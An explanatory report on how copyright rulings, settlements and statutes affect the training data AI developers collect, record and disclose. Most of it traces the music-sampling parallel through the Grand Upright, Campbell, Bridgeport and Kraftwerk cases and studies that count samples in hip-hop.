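# How copyright rulings change the data AI developers collect and disclose

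## Copyright, training data and what a legal shock is

Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, photograph or article the exclusive right to copy it and to decide who else may. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from examples, and the companies that build them copy millions of such works, often without asking. Dozens of lawsuits concern whether they needed permission. When a court rules in one of these cases, a company pays to settle one, or a legislature changes the law, some way of obtaining data can quickly become much more expensive or much cheaper. Developers then have reason to change the data they use and how much they tell the public about it, though they may change one without the other.

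### From web page to training set

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make its predictions more accurate. This takes a great deal of text. Google researchers trained one 2022 model on more than 2 billion documents. About 4 million of them were books, which made up roughly a fifth of the data by size, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study by the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them.

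Developers first collect training data by running crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically and save what they find, or by downloading the results of someone else's crawl. The best-known archive, Common Crawl, holds over 250 billion pages. Scraped collections like this made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers also license material from publishers and data brokers, reuse what their own customers type or upload, and in some cases download from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies of books and papers. Companies often describe their data as "publicly available", which means only that someone could download it. The Pile, a dataset behind several language models, contains both Wikipedia, whose text anyone may reuse under an open licence, and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source.

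After collecting raw data, developers curate it. Filtering programs remove duplicates, mislabelled images and junk; for LAION-5B, a large image dataset, filtering removed 90% of the 50 billion candidate image-and-caption pairs. Cleaning programs cut the useless parts of a document, such as menu buttons and "like" counters, and sometimes remove the author's name and copyright notice too. Developers then combine several sources into one dataset (the Pile has 22) and decide how often to draw on each during training. Finally, they convert the text into tokens, short fragments that each correspond to a number, and load the result onto fast storage for training. Many keep the dataset for the next model.

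Outsiders rarely see how AI developers copy and process training data, but the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes one developer's process. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic kept a central library of digital books. For each book it chose for training, it made a working copy from the library, then a cleaned copy, then a tokenized copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs argued that the finished model amounted to a fourth, "compressed" copy, and the court assumed this for the sake of argument. Anthropic conceded that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical.

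### Which copies the law can reach

US law gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights, and the most important here is reproduction, the right to make copies. An owner who sues has to show that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied something original in the work. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas. A licence is the owner's permission to do what would otherwise infringe, usually for a stated use and often for a fee.

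The U.S. Copyright Office went through the process step by step and concluded that nearly all of it involves copying in the legal sense.

| Step | Resulting copy | Does the reproduction right reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading, scraping or scanning | A full copy on the developer's storage | Yes |
| Filtering, cleaning, converting, compiling | New versions, often several | Yes |
| Loading onto fast storage | Another full copy | Yes |
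| Feeding batches to the model | Brief copies in memory | Perhaps, if they last more than a moment |
| The finished weights | Passages or images the model has memorized, in encoded form | Disputed |

Deleting the data after training does not undo the copying. The dispute over whether a model's weights also contain copies is partly about size. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes and its training images around 80,000, so the model cannot contain them all. But a model can contain some of its training images. When researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into an image model, it produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from the training data. The Copyright Office's position is that copying the weights infringes only if they retain a substantial amount of a work's protected expression, which has to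 be shown for each work.

A developer's legal exposure is clearest at the start, when it acquires and curates data, and what it does then affects everything that follows. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the production of generative AI into eight stages and argue that lawyers cannot judge any stage alone, since even the legal status of a model's output can depend on how someone assembled the dataset.

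### Fair use and the price of losing

Because the copying itself is hard to deny, most US cases come down to fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** A use that does something new with the work has a better claim than one that replaces it, and a non-commercial use has a better claim than a commercial one.
- **Nature of the work.** Copying factual writing is easier to defend than copying fiction or music.
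- **Amount taken.** Copying a little, relative to the whole, is easier to defend than copying everything.
- **Effect on the market.** Harm to sales of the work, or to the market for licensing it, counts against the copier. Lawyers often call this the market factor.

No formula combines the fair use factors, and the defendant must prove that its use was fair. Courts can judge different uses of the same work separately. In the Anthropic case, the judge found that training on the authors' books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper by California Legislature staff for a December 2025 hearing, counted more than 50 pending suits and called the legality of training unsettled.

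Legal uncertainty matters more because losing can be expensive. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, a copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 per work, as it "considers just", and up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum drops to $200 if the defendant proves that the infringement was innocent, according to Stahl and Tashman's *Statutory Damages*. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for offering this choice, and say the statute gives courts little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. In practice, awards tend to be near the bottom of the range, though very large ones are not rare.

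The statute awards damages per work, however many times each is copied, so a developer that copies a thousand novels once each faces a thousand awards. The breadth that makes a training set valuable therefore also increases the developer's potential liability. If every book in Books3 had a registered copyright and every owner won, damages would total about $147 million at the ordinary minimum and $29.5 billion at the wilful maximum. Real exposure would be lower because some books would fail one condition or the other, but nobody can predict where between such figures a court would set the total.

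### The European exception

The European Union has specific copyright exceptions for text and data mining instead of a four-factor test. *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, which member states had to write into their own laws, defines mining broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions doing scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, but they must have lawful access to the work and may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. The Article 4 exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the work, which for online material can be done with a machine-readable signal.

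Website owners commonly put this reservation, known as the opt-out, in robots.txt, a small file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Stober and Dornis (2025) point out in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that no technical standard exists for opt-outs, and that some lawyers think an ordinary sentence on a website is enough because software can now read it.

Stober and Dornis also dispute that the exception covers generative AI at all. They argue that data mining extracts knowledge from a collection, whereas generative training aims to produce new material that resembles the collection. They acknowledge that most European opinion disagrees with them. The wording of the definition supports the majority view, as does the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose models to respect Article 4 opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 had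 no bearing on training. Stober and Dornis regard the AI Act as mainly a product-safety law, which weakens this inference but does not remove it. A Hungarian court has referred the issue to the EU's Court of Justice in a news publisher's case against Google. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, the future of advanced AI training in Europe depends on the answer.

A developer relying on fair use copies first and defends the whole project later if someone sues. A developer relying on Article 4 instead has to check each source for an opt-out before copying, and needs some record that it did.

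### What counts as a legal shock

A legal shock is a ruling, settlement or statute that abruptly changes the expected cost of a practice. The expected cost is what a developer would pay if it lost, multiplied by its chance of losing, plus the cost of defending itself whether it wins or loses. A shock can lower or raise it. The Anthropic order did both, holding that training on purchased books is fair use and that downloading pirated ones is not.

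Rulings, settlements and statutes change that cost in different ways. A ruling decides a dispute between particular parties, and other judges may follow its reasoning. An appeals court's reasoning binds the trial courts beneath it, but a trial court's binds no other court. A settlement decides no legal question and so sets no precedent, but it puts a public price on a kind of conduct, as when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. A statute applies to everyone in its territory from a set date, and it can create duties that no copyright suit would, such as publishing information about training data.

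Filing a suit does not change the law, because a complaint contains only allegations. But it costs money immediately and can lead to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records. It also shows every other developer that owners of that kind of work are willing to sue. Anyone who dates a change in developers' behaviour to a famous ruling therefore has to check whether the change began earlier, when the suits were filed.

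Anthropic, for example, had downloaded more than seven million pirated books by July 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found from internal documents that the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. Turvey wrote to publishers about licences, let those talks lapse, and turned to buying print books in bulk and scanning them. Authors and newspapers had sued other developers in 2023, but authors did not sue Anthropic until August 2024, and the ruling came in June 2025. Worry about an unsettled legal question was therefore enough to make the company spend many millions of dollars on print books, although it kept the pirated files.

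### Collecting, recording and publishing

A developer has at least three data practices it can change. It decides which works to collect for storage and training, what to record internally about provenance (where each piece of data came from and on what terms), and what to publish in technical papers, dataset descriptions or legally required summaries. "Anthropic changed its data practices" would be a poor summary of that episode because it doesn't specify which of these changed.

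The Anthropic order shows that a company can keep detailed records of its training data and still resist disclosing them. Anthropic built its own catalogue of the print books it bought. It also had a spreadsheet listing what went into the data mixes for its various models. It handed the spreadsheet over in the lawsuit and then took it back, which led to a further dispute with the authors whose books were at issue.

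Legal risk can push what a developer collects, records and publishes in opposite directions. A developer that has just watched a competitor lose over pirated books may stop collecting from shadow libraries. It may keep more records, because a defendant claiming fair use has to prove its case, and the judge in the Anthropic case held gaps in the evidence against the company. But anything it writes down may surface in discovery, which is a reason to record less. It may also publish less, because a public list of datasets could help the next plaintiff write a complaint. Someone reading only its technical papers would see the company becoming more secretive and could easily miss that it had stopped using shadow libraries. Conversely, a disclosure statute can make a developer describe its scraping publicly while it goes on scraping as before.

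### Why people compare it with music sampling

People most often compare AI training to sampling, the practice of copying a piece of an existing recording into a new one. Hip-hop producers of the late 1980s built whole tracks this way, often without permission, until a court ruled against the rapper Biz Markie in 1991 for using a Gilbert O'Sullivan song. *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* (2023) describes the case as a landmark that, for some scholars, marks the symbolic end of hip-hop's golden age. The parallel is attractive because sampling technology made copying easy, creators copied before the courts intervened, and a licensing trade followed. People draw opposite lessons from this history. In *The AI copyright war*, Kravitz (2025), a mediator of entertainment disputes, sees a model for peace through predictable licensing, whereas PopMatters' *Creative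 License*, an excerpt from a book on sampling, says the licensing system narrowed what producers could make. Mannis-Gardner goes furthest in *Why AI is sampling and how that will affect the future*, declaring that AI is sampling and that the existing clearance system (permission from rights holders before release) can therefore handle it. She runs a clearance business, which is a reason for some caution, but she also names the main weakness in the parallel. Everyone knows which recording a producer sampled and how much of it, but it is often unclear how much any one song contributed to a model's output. An author may also be unable to tell that a book was used in training, whereas a rights holder can hear a sample on the radio.

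## The sampling rulings and the clearance system

The clearance system that Mannis-Gardner would extend to AI is older than the ruling commonly credited with creating it. Musicians and record companies fought over borrowed music throughout the 1980s and mostly settled in private. When Biz Markie lost in court in December 1991, Warner Bros. Records, which distributed his label's albums, already had a department for obtaining permission.

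### Settlements before 1991

The first rap single to reach the US Top 40, the Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" (1979), caused a copyright dispute even though it contained no sample. The group's backing musicians replayed the bass line of Chic's "Good Times". Chic's Nile Rodgers and Bernard Edwards threatened to sue and settled for songwriting credits (Lee and Mimler, 2023, *‘Do the Right Thing’ or ‘Fight the Power?’*). Musicians now call replaying a passage of an older song interpolation, and it requires permission for the song but not for the recording.

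Affordable digital samplers became available from 1984, and lawsuits over copied recordings soon followed. The funk musician Jimmy Castor sued the Beastie Boys in 1987 over a short sample of his vocals, and they settled. Queen and David Bowie received a settlement and credits after Vanilla Ice used the bass line of "Under Pressure" in "Ice Ice Baby" (1990).

The best-known of these disputes involved De La Soul. A one-minute interlude on their 1989 album *3 Feet High and Rising* loops a few seconds of the Turtles' 1968 record "You Showed Me" under a French lesson. Two former Turtles sued, and the parties settled for $1.7 million according to press reports, though the group has disputed that figure. Members of De La Soul have said their label cleared other samples on the album but not this one. If so, clearance was already routine enough in 1989 for a label to choose which samples to clear.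 None of these cases produced a ruling, so nobody knew how a judge would treat a sample.

### Grand Upright and the permission letter

Biz Markie's "Alone Again", on his 1991 album *I Need a Haircut*, used a looped piano passage and three words from Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". Before the album's release, Markie's lawyer sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother and agent and asked for consent. O'Sullivan did not consent, and the label, Cold Chillin', released the album anyway. Grand Upright Music, which claimed the copyrights, asked a federal court in New York for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the infringement while the case continued.

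In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc*, the defendants admitted the copying, so Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy (1991) treated ownership of the copyrights as the only issue. He had O'Sullivan's testimony and deeds transferring the copyrights to the plaintiff. But he wrote that the "most persuasive evidence" was that the defendants had asked for a licence, because nobody would agree to pay for material that no valid copyright covered.

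This reasoning is weak. The letter shows that Markie's lawyer thought either that somebody probably owned the song or that asking was cheaper than being sued. It was addressed to O'Sullivan's brother, so it can't show that Grand Upright was the owner. The deeds and the testimony were enough to decide ownership without it.

Duffy also used the request to show that the defendants knew they were infringing. Every defendant who testified knew that a sample needed clearance, and Warner had its own department for this. He quoted another letter, dated 16 August, in which Markie's lawyers complained that Cold Chillin' had released the record while other clearance requests were pending, although it had cooperated properly over some Eagles samples. The lawyers were trying to shift the blame to the label. For Duffy, their letter was evidence against everyone. He found a "callous disregard for the law",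 granted the injunction on 17 December 1991 and referred the case to the US Attorney to consider prosecution. He dismissed the argument that other rappers did the same as "totally specious". Prosecutors brought no charges. Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!*

The opinion opens with "Thou shalt not steal" and cites no earlier copyright case. Duffy did not discuss fair use, or whether a sample could be too short to matter. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised him for setting a harsh rule without giving musicians standards they could rely on. The facts were also unusually bad for the defence. According to a commentary published by GW Law, nothing in Markie's track was original except his performance and his "gibberish".

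The decision showed labels that a federal judge was willing to stop an album and invite a prosecution. This made releasing an uncleared sample much riskier, even though the legal rule had barely changed. *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014) describes the decision as "mandating the clearing of every sample", but Duffy did not order that, and as a trial judge he could not have bound other courts.

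The opinion is also good evidence that sample clearance existed before the ruling, because it rests on earlier letters and on depositions taken that November. Warner had a clearance department. Artists' lawyers sent out tapes and asked for terms, rights holders refused, and labels and artists argued over who was responsible for missing permissions. But Cold Chillin' was willing to release an album without waiting for answers. The ruling therefore can't have invented clearance, though it may have turned a step that labels sometimes skipped into a condition of release. Measuring how much the songs themselves changed would require counting samples.

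### How a sample gets cleared

Most records carry two copyrights, usually with different owners, and a sample normally uses both.

| | Composition | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Melody and words, whoever performs them | One particular performance, as captured on the record |
| Whom to ask | The music publisher of each songwriter | Usually the record label |
| Usual price | A share of the new song's songwriting income, often with an advance | An upfront fee, a royalty on each copy, or both |
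| Needed for an interpolation? | Yes | No |

The producer or label first has to find the owners. This can be hard for older or obscure records, whose rights may have changed hands several times, and Willey points out that a label can spend a lot on the search without success. If the sampled record itself contains samples, the owners of those have to be found too. When Jay-Z sampled less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice for "Takeover", he also had to license the other samples in KRS-One's song, even though his listeners would hear none of them.

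The next step is to send the request with a copy of the new track. Permission is cheapest early, because a producer who has not finished the song can still drop the sample. But Danny Rubin, a clearance specialist whom Willey cites, says most licensors want to hear the song before they agree. By then, the owner knows that the producer has built the track around the sample.

The parties then negotiate the price. An upfront fee is the same however well the record sells, while a royalty takes a share of the income from every copy sold. Royalty shares given to several owners add up. If a song uses three samples and each publisher wants 40% of the songwriting income, the publishers are asking for 120% in total, and the song cannot be released on those terms. Clearance costs therefore weigh most heavily on music assembled from many samples, even if no single owner is unreasonable.

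Any owner can also refuse permission. US law lets anyone record a cover version of a published song without the songwriter's consent, at a royalty rate set by the government, but there is no such compulsory licence for sampling a recording. One refusal can waste the money already spent on clearing the other samples in a track.

Recording contracts usually put much of this risk on the artist. The artist promises that the record infringes nobody's rights and agrees to cover the label's losses if it does, and the label commonly recovers clearance fees from the artist's royalties. The argument in the Markie letters was partly about this risk, because his lawyers suspected that Cold Chillin' had released the album expecting to "look to Biz" if trouble came.

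Artists and labels often hire a clearance house, a firm like Mannis-Gardner's that knows the owners, makes the requests and negotiates the fees. Willey says independent musicians, who lack contacts at the publishers, are likely to wait longer and pay more.

### What two classic albums would have cost

In *Creative License*, Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated what this system would have done to two albums famous for their dense sampling, *Paul's Boutique*, which the Beastie Boys released in 1989, and *Fear of a Black Planet*, which Public Enemy released a year later. They priced the albums' samples at the rates of the later licensing market. According to Willey, they found that Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on each copy sold and the Beastie Boys $7.87, so a label would never have released either album in that form.

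The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The music stays the same.** Producers facing these prices would have used fewer samples, replayed some passages or chosen obscure records. The figures therefore show that the albums as they exist were unaffordable. They don't tell us what the groups would have made instead.
- **Later prices apply.** Rights holders charged these rates once sampling had become a business and labels had come to expect to pay. A producer asking in 1989 might have paid much less.
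- **Everyone says yes.** Pricing every sample leaves out owners who would have refused, so the true obstacle could have been larger.
- **The licences are bought before release.** An owner who discovers a sample on a finished album can usually demand more.

The conclusion that royalties would have exceeded the income from a record is more secure than the exact figures, because with so many samples even modest royalties would have been enough. But the estimates use later prices, and Duffy's ruling set no prices. They also cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of hip-hop's commercial success, which gave copyright owners a reason to charge more.

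### Campbell and the right to go ahead without permission

The Supreme Court considered a rap group's use of an earlier song in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), though the claim concerned the composition rather than a sample. In 1989 the manager of 2 Live Crew asked the publisher of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for permission to parody the song, and offered credit and payment. The publisher refused, but the group released its version anyway. The publisher sued after the group had sold almost a quarter of a million copies.

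An appeals court had ruled against the group, largely because its use was commercial, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter wrote that a commercial use may still be fair, and that the more a new work transforms the old one, the less its commercial character matters. A parody has to borrow from its target to comment on it. The Court did not decide whether 2 Live Crew's use was fair, and sent the case back for evidence on whether the group had taken too much of the music and whether its song harmed the market for non-parody rap versions of Orbison's. The parties then settled.

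The publisher had argued, much as Duffy had reasoned, that the request for permission counted against the group. Souter rejected this in a footnote, writing that the offer might have been a good-faith attempt to avoid a lawsuit and that if a use is fair, "no permission need be sought or granted". A refusal therefore doesn't count against a fair use defence. The footnote did not overrule *Grand Upright*, where the issues were ownership and knowledge, but it removed most of the basis for Duffy's inference. It also means that negotiating before copying is not in itself an admission that a licence was needed, which matters for AI developers who approach publishers about licences and then train without them.

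### How short is too short?

Copyright law generally ignores trivial (*de minimis*) copying. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether this applies to samples, and the answer depends on which of the two copyrights is at issue.

*Newton v. Diamond* (2004) concerned the copyright in a composition. The Beastie Boys had paid a record label $1,000 for the right to sample a six-second passage of the flautist James Newton's "Choir", but they had no licence from Newton, who owned the composition. The passage consisted of three sung notes over one held flute note. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, disregarded the distinctive features of Newton's performance because the group had licensed it. The court ruled for the Beastie Boys because an average listener would not recognise the remaining three notes, about 2% of the piece, as Newton's composition.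 The case shows that much of a sample's value may lie in the sound rather than the notes.

*Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) concerned the recording. The rap group N.W.A. had copied a two-second guitar figure from a Funkadelic record, lowered its pitch and looped it, and the track later appeared in a film. The trial judge thought that no reasonable jury would find the copying significant. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, reversed, writing "Get a license or do not sample," a line that labels have quoted ever since.

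The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which allows others to imitate a recording as long as they make the new one entirely from independently recorded sounds. The judges inferred that a record containing any copied sound, however brief, infringes. They also argued that a clear rule is easy to follow and enforce, that nobody samples by accident, and that the owner cannot charge much more than it would cost to replay the riff in a studio. Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, gives reason to doubt the last point in an interview quoted by Willey. He says that a guitar lifted from a record "is going to hit differently" because it carries the original's compression and equalization. Replaying the notes is therefore only a partial substitute, which lets the owner charge more.

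The Ninth Circuit rejected *Bridgeport* in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). Madonna's producer had allegedly copied a 0.23-second horn hit from an older disco record into "Vogue". The majority held that the sentence in the statute allowing imitations of a recording limits the owner's rights, so it cannot be read as extending them to every fragment. It also found that ordinary listeners wouldn't recognise the horns. One judge dissented and would have followed the Sixth Circuit. The majority has the better argument on the statute, because the rule that trivial copying doesn't count applies to other kinds of work and Congress gave no clear sign of abolishing it for recordings.

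The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and *Salsoul* changed label practice less than one might expect. Labels sell records in every state, so they have to consider the strictest court in which an owner might sue. The Ninth Circuit's rule protects only samples that listeners wouldn't recognise, and many producers choose samples because listeners will recognise them. Fair use can protect recognisable samples, as it did for a Drake track that used about 35 seconds of a spoken piece by the jazz organist Jimmy Smith. But Drake's label had licensed the recording, and it took years of litigation over the composition to win. A licence is often cheaper than risking statutory damages and a possible injunction. The large labels also own catalogues that others sample, so they collect licence fees as well as paying them.

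### American cases in 2026

Most sampling disputes still end in settlements, according to Soocher (2026) in *Recent Court Decisions In Music Sampling Litigations*. The dispute over "Hurricane", from the album *Donda* (2021) by Ye, formerly Kanye West, was an exception. In July 2020, a producer working with Ye texted the producer DJ Khalil to start clearing an instrumental that Khalil had made with other musicians. The parties later disagreed about whether hip-hop artists customarily settle the division of income before a release. In February 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed most of the suit, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Judge Tosses Bulk Of Copyright Suit Over Ye's 'Donda' Album*. The judge let one narrow claim continue, over whether earlier demo versions contained an unauthorised sample.

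One suit made a broader claim, to a drum and bass pattern. *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists the elements the plaintiffs claimed, including a tambourine that plays through the whole bar and a synthesized bass note on beats one and three. Owning such a pattern would give the plaintiffs a claim against musicians who had never used the original recording, including those who replayed the pattern themselves (interpolation).

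### Kraftwerk against Pelham

The longest sampling case began in Germany in 1999, when Kraftwerk's founders sued the producer Moses Pelham. In 1997 he had looped two seconds of rhythm from the band's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) under "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. The founders won in a Hamburg court in 2004. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled that sampling even a tiny fragment of a recording requires permission, unless the sampler could not have recreated the sound independently. The country's Constitutional Court set that ruling aside in 2016 because it gave too little weight to artistic freedom.

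The German judges next referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2019 that sampling without permission can infringe a record producer's rights, but not if the sample is altered enough to be unrecognisable to the ear. This is close to the Ninth Circuit's position. The exception did not help Pelham because his loop was recognisable.

On 7 June 2021 Germany introduced a copyright exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, and in 2022 a Hamburg appeals court found that "Nur mir" qualified as a pastiche from that date. Kraftwerk's Ralf Hütter appealed, and the German judges asked the EU court what "pastiche" meant. It answered in April 2026. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses its protected elements in a recognisable "artistic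 or creative dialogue" with it. A tribute or an openly stylistic imitation can qualify, but concealed copying doesn't. The artist's intention doesn't matter as long as somebody familiar with the original would recognise the dialogue.

The Federal Court of Justice applied this test on 3 September 2026 and rejected Hütter's appeal. The sample still counts as copying (Fiedler 2026, *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit*), but the exception has permitted it since June 2021. Other samplers must meet the same conditions case by case and not interfere with the normal exploitation of the original. Hütter says that Pelham still owes damages for earlier years (Schwarzkopp 2026, *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*).

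Under the European rulings, a sample needs no licence if listeners can't recognise it, and it may need none if they can recognise it and the new song responds to the old one. A recognisable sample used only because it sounds good still needs a licence. Pelham's lawyer says that the judgment brings legal certainty. The German music industry association disagrees. It says that if moving a loop into another genre is enough to count as dialogue, nobody can tell which commercial samples must still be paid for. Its chairman, Florian Drücke, fears that unlicensed use would erode the licensing market, and he has the same worry about generative AI.

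## What changed in hip-hop after the 1991 ruling

Hip-hop producers went on sampling after Judge Duffy's December 1991 ruling, but they put fewer samples in each song and chose different kinds. If the ruling had ended sample-based hip-hop, as is commonly said, fewer songs would contain samples afterward, and the decline would not have begun before the ruling. Several researchers have counted samples, and neither prediction holds up well.

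### Five celebrated groups

*How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (Sewell, 2014) analyses five groups that released sample-based music both before and after the ruling: Salt-N-Pepa, A Tribe Called Quest, Public Enemy, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys. It sorts every sample by its function in the song. Structural samples loop continuously and supply the groove. Surface samples sit on top of the groove, such as a brass hit once a bar or a burst of piano that interrupts a verse. Lyric samples contain recognisable words, which may appear once or return as a hook.

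The groups averaged 4.1 samples per song in 1989 and 4.0 in 1990, then 2.7 in 1991 and 1.9 in 1993. *All Samples Cleared!* (Saúde, 2020), a master's thesis on the ruling, summarises Sewell's other findings. After 1991 the groups tended to loop one record instead of layering pieces of several, and they almost stopped using surface samples. They sampled more lyrics, mostly from other rap records, because rappers had an unspoken rule against suing each other over words. They also took some samples from their own earlier tracks, which was the safest choice.

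Sewell's method probably understates how much the groups cut back, because she counted a groove assembled from several records as one "aggregate" sample. Tone Loc's "Funky Cold Medina" (1989), for example, combines a cowbell from the Rolling Stones, drums from the Gap Band, a full-band passage from Foreigner and a guitar from Kiss, but this groove counts once. A group that replaced such a collage with a loop from a single record would have dropped three sources without changing its structural count.

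Sewell does not regard the result as simply a loss. She found that the groups adapted in inventive ways, whereas she thinks scholars such as McLeod and DiCola see only harm in the clearance system. However, four of her five groups were famous for sampling more than their contemporaries, so their records can't show what happened to hip-hop as a whole.

### Three hundred charting songs

In her doctoral thesis, *All Samples Cleared!*, McLeish (2020) counted samples in 307 songs that charted between 1988 and 1993, about 50 for each year. She drew the songs from Billboard's main singles, R&B and rap charts, so the set includes MC Hammer, Vanilla Ice and other pop-rap acts that histories of sampling usually leave out. She found most samples through WhoSampled, a user-contributed database of samples, and checked the entries by ear. Unlike Sewell, she counted each source in a layered groove separately.

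| Year | Samples per song (Sewell) | Samples per song (McLeish) | Most samples in one song (McLeish) | Songs with no sample (McLeish) | Songs with an interpolation (McLeish) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 23 | 15% | 45% |
| 1989 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 20 | 11% | 39% |
| 1990 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 17 | 11% | 38% |
| 1991 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 14 | 10% | 43% |
| 1992 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 11 | 14% | 38% |
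| 1993 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7 | 6% | 60% |

McLeish's average peaked in 1990, a year after Sewell's, and had fallen by more than 40% by 1993. The averages don't show how unusual the densest songs were. Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" had 23 samples in 1988, and no other song in her set that year had more than nine. Dense sampling then spread, and nine songs in her set had ten or more samples by 1990, but none did by 1993. Songs with more than 15 samples had always been rare, and the last one in her set charted in 1990, the year before the ruling that is sometimes said to have ended them.

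The share of songs with no samples rose slightly in 1992 and then fell to 6%, the lowest figure in the six years. With about 50 songs a year, the drop from 14% to 6% is a difference of only a few songs, which is not enough to conclude that sampling became more widespread. But the ruling clearly did not drive samples out of the charts.

The decline may be somewhat smaller than the counts suggest. A producer who feared a lawsuit had good reason to disguise a sample, and a well-disguised sample is likely to be missing from the database and to go unnoticed by a careful listener. But disguise is unlikely to explain the whole change, because samples that had been easy to hear, such as interjected voices and horn hits, also became scarcer.

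### A test that found no effect

Saúde's own study used an interrupted time series, which measures something at regular intervals before and after an event to see whether the later measurements depart from the earlier trend. She took the top 50 songs from Billboard's hip-hop and R&B chart in four weeks of each year from 1990 to 1993. That gave her 800 entries from 16 charts, eight from before the ruling and eight from after. She looked up each song on WhoSampled.

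She expected fewer samples after the ruling and a larger share of interpolations. She also expected more songs from major labels, because she thought artists would want a large company's protection against lawsuits. Her tests supported none of these expectations. The average number of samples per chart rose from 48 to 63, close to the 65 or so predicted by extending the trend from before the ruling. Interpolations increased from 18.8% to 25.6% of the borrowed passages, but the figure varied so much from chart to chart that the increase was not statistically significant. The major labels' share declined, if anything.

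These results are weak evidence that the ruling had no effect. Eight observations on each side could reveal only a large and sudden change, and Saúde herself says she had too few for firm conclusions. Her charts also mixed rap with R&B and averaged about one sample per song, against three or four in McLeish's set, so R&B producers who were just taking up sampling could have offset a decline in sampling in rap.

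WhoSampled also had no information on about 16 of the 50 songs in a typical chart before the ruling, and on about 11 afterwards. Better coverage of later songs would by itself make sampling appear to grow. Among only the songs with information, the average still rose, but by less, from about 1.4 samples per song to 1.6. This comparison assumes that the undocumented songs resembled the documented ones, which is doubtful, since users are more likely to document a song when they notice a sample in it.

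Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, studied the broader question of how court decisions that strengthen copyright affect reuse, and reached a firmer conclusion with a purpose-built dataset. Sampling in hip-hop fell significantly after the 1991 decision. Nearly all of the fall came from songs using fewer samples, and the chance that a new song would contain any changed little. This agrees with McLeish's counts and helps explain how Saúde could miss the change, since a test based on a mixed chart is poorly suited to detecting a drop in samples per song among a minority of songs.

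### The ruling, the lawsuits or the music

Watson's estimate dates the decline to the 1991 decision, but the other counts suggest that the timing varied. Duffy ruled on 17 December 1991, when almost every record of that year was already on sale. Sewell's groups had already cut back from 4.0 samples per song to 2.7. In McLeish's wider set, the average barely moved in 1991, and most of the decline came in the next two years. The most celebrated samplers therefore seem to have cut back before any judge had ruled, while much of the rest of the chart did so afterwards.

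The account of Chuck D, Public Enemy's lead rapper, fits this order. He says the group had to change its whole style "by 1991" because defending against a claim was too expensive, and that cost did not depend on a ruling. Anyone who had heard about the De La Soul or Vanilla Ice settlements knew that owners were demanding money, and a group that used fragments of dozens of records had dozens of potential claimants. Willey (2014) likewise says that the prospect of legal fees, along with settlements that mostly favoured copyright owners, pushed labels into clearing everything. Saúde notes that other sampling suits were filed four days before and four days after Duffy's decision. A comparison of music before and after the ruling therefore picks up the effects of this whole wave of claims.

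The delay between recording and charting also makes the ruling's effects harder to isolate. Most songs on the charts in early 1992 were finished before the ruling, so its effects should have appeared gradually, and the longer they took to appear, the more time other influences had to change the music.

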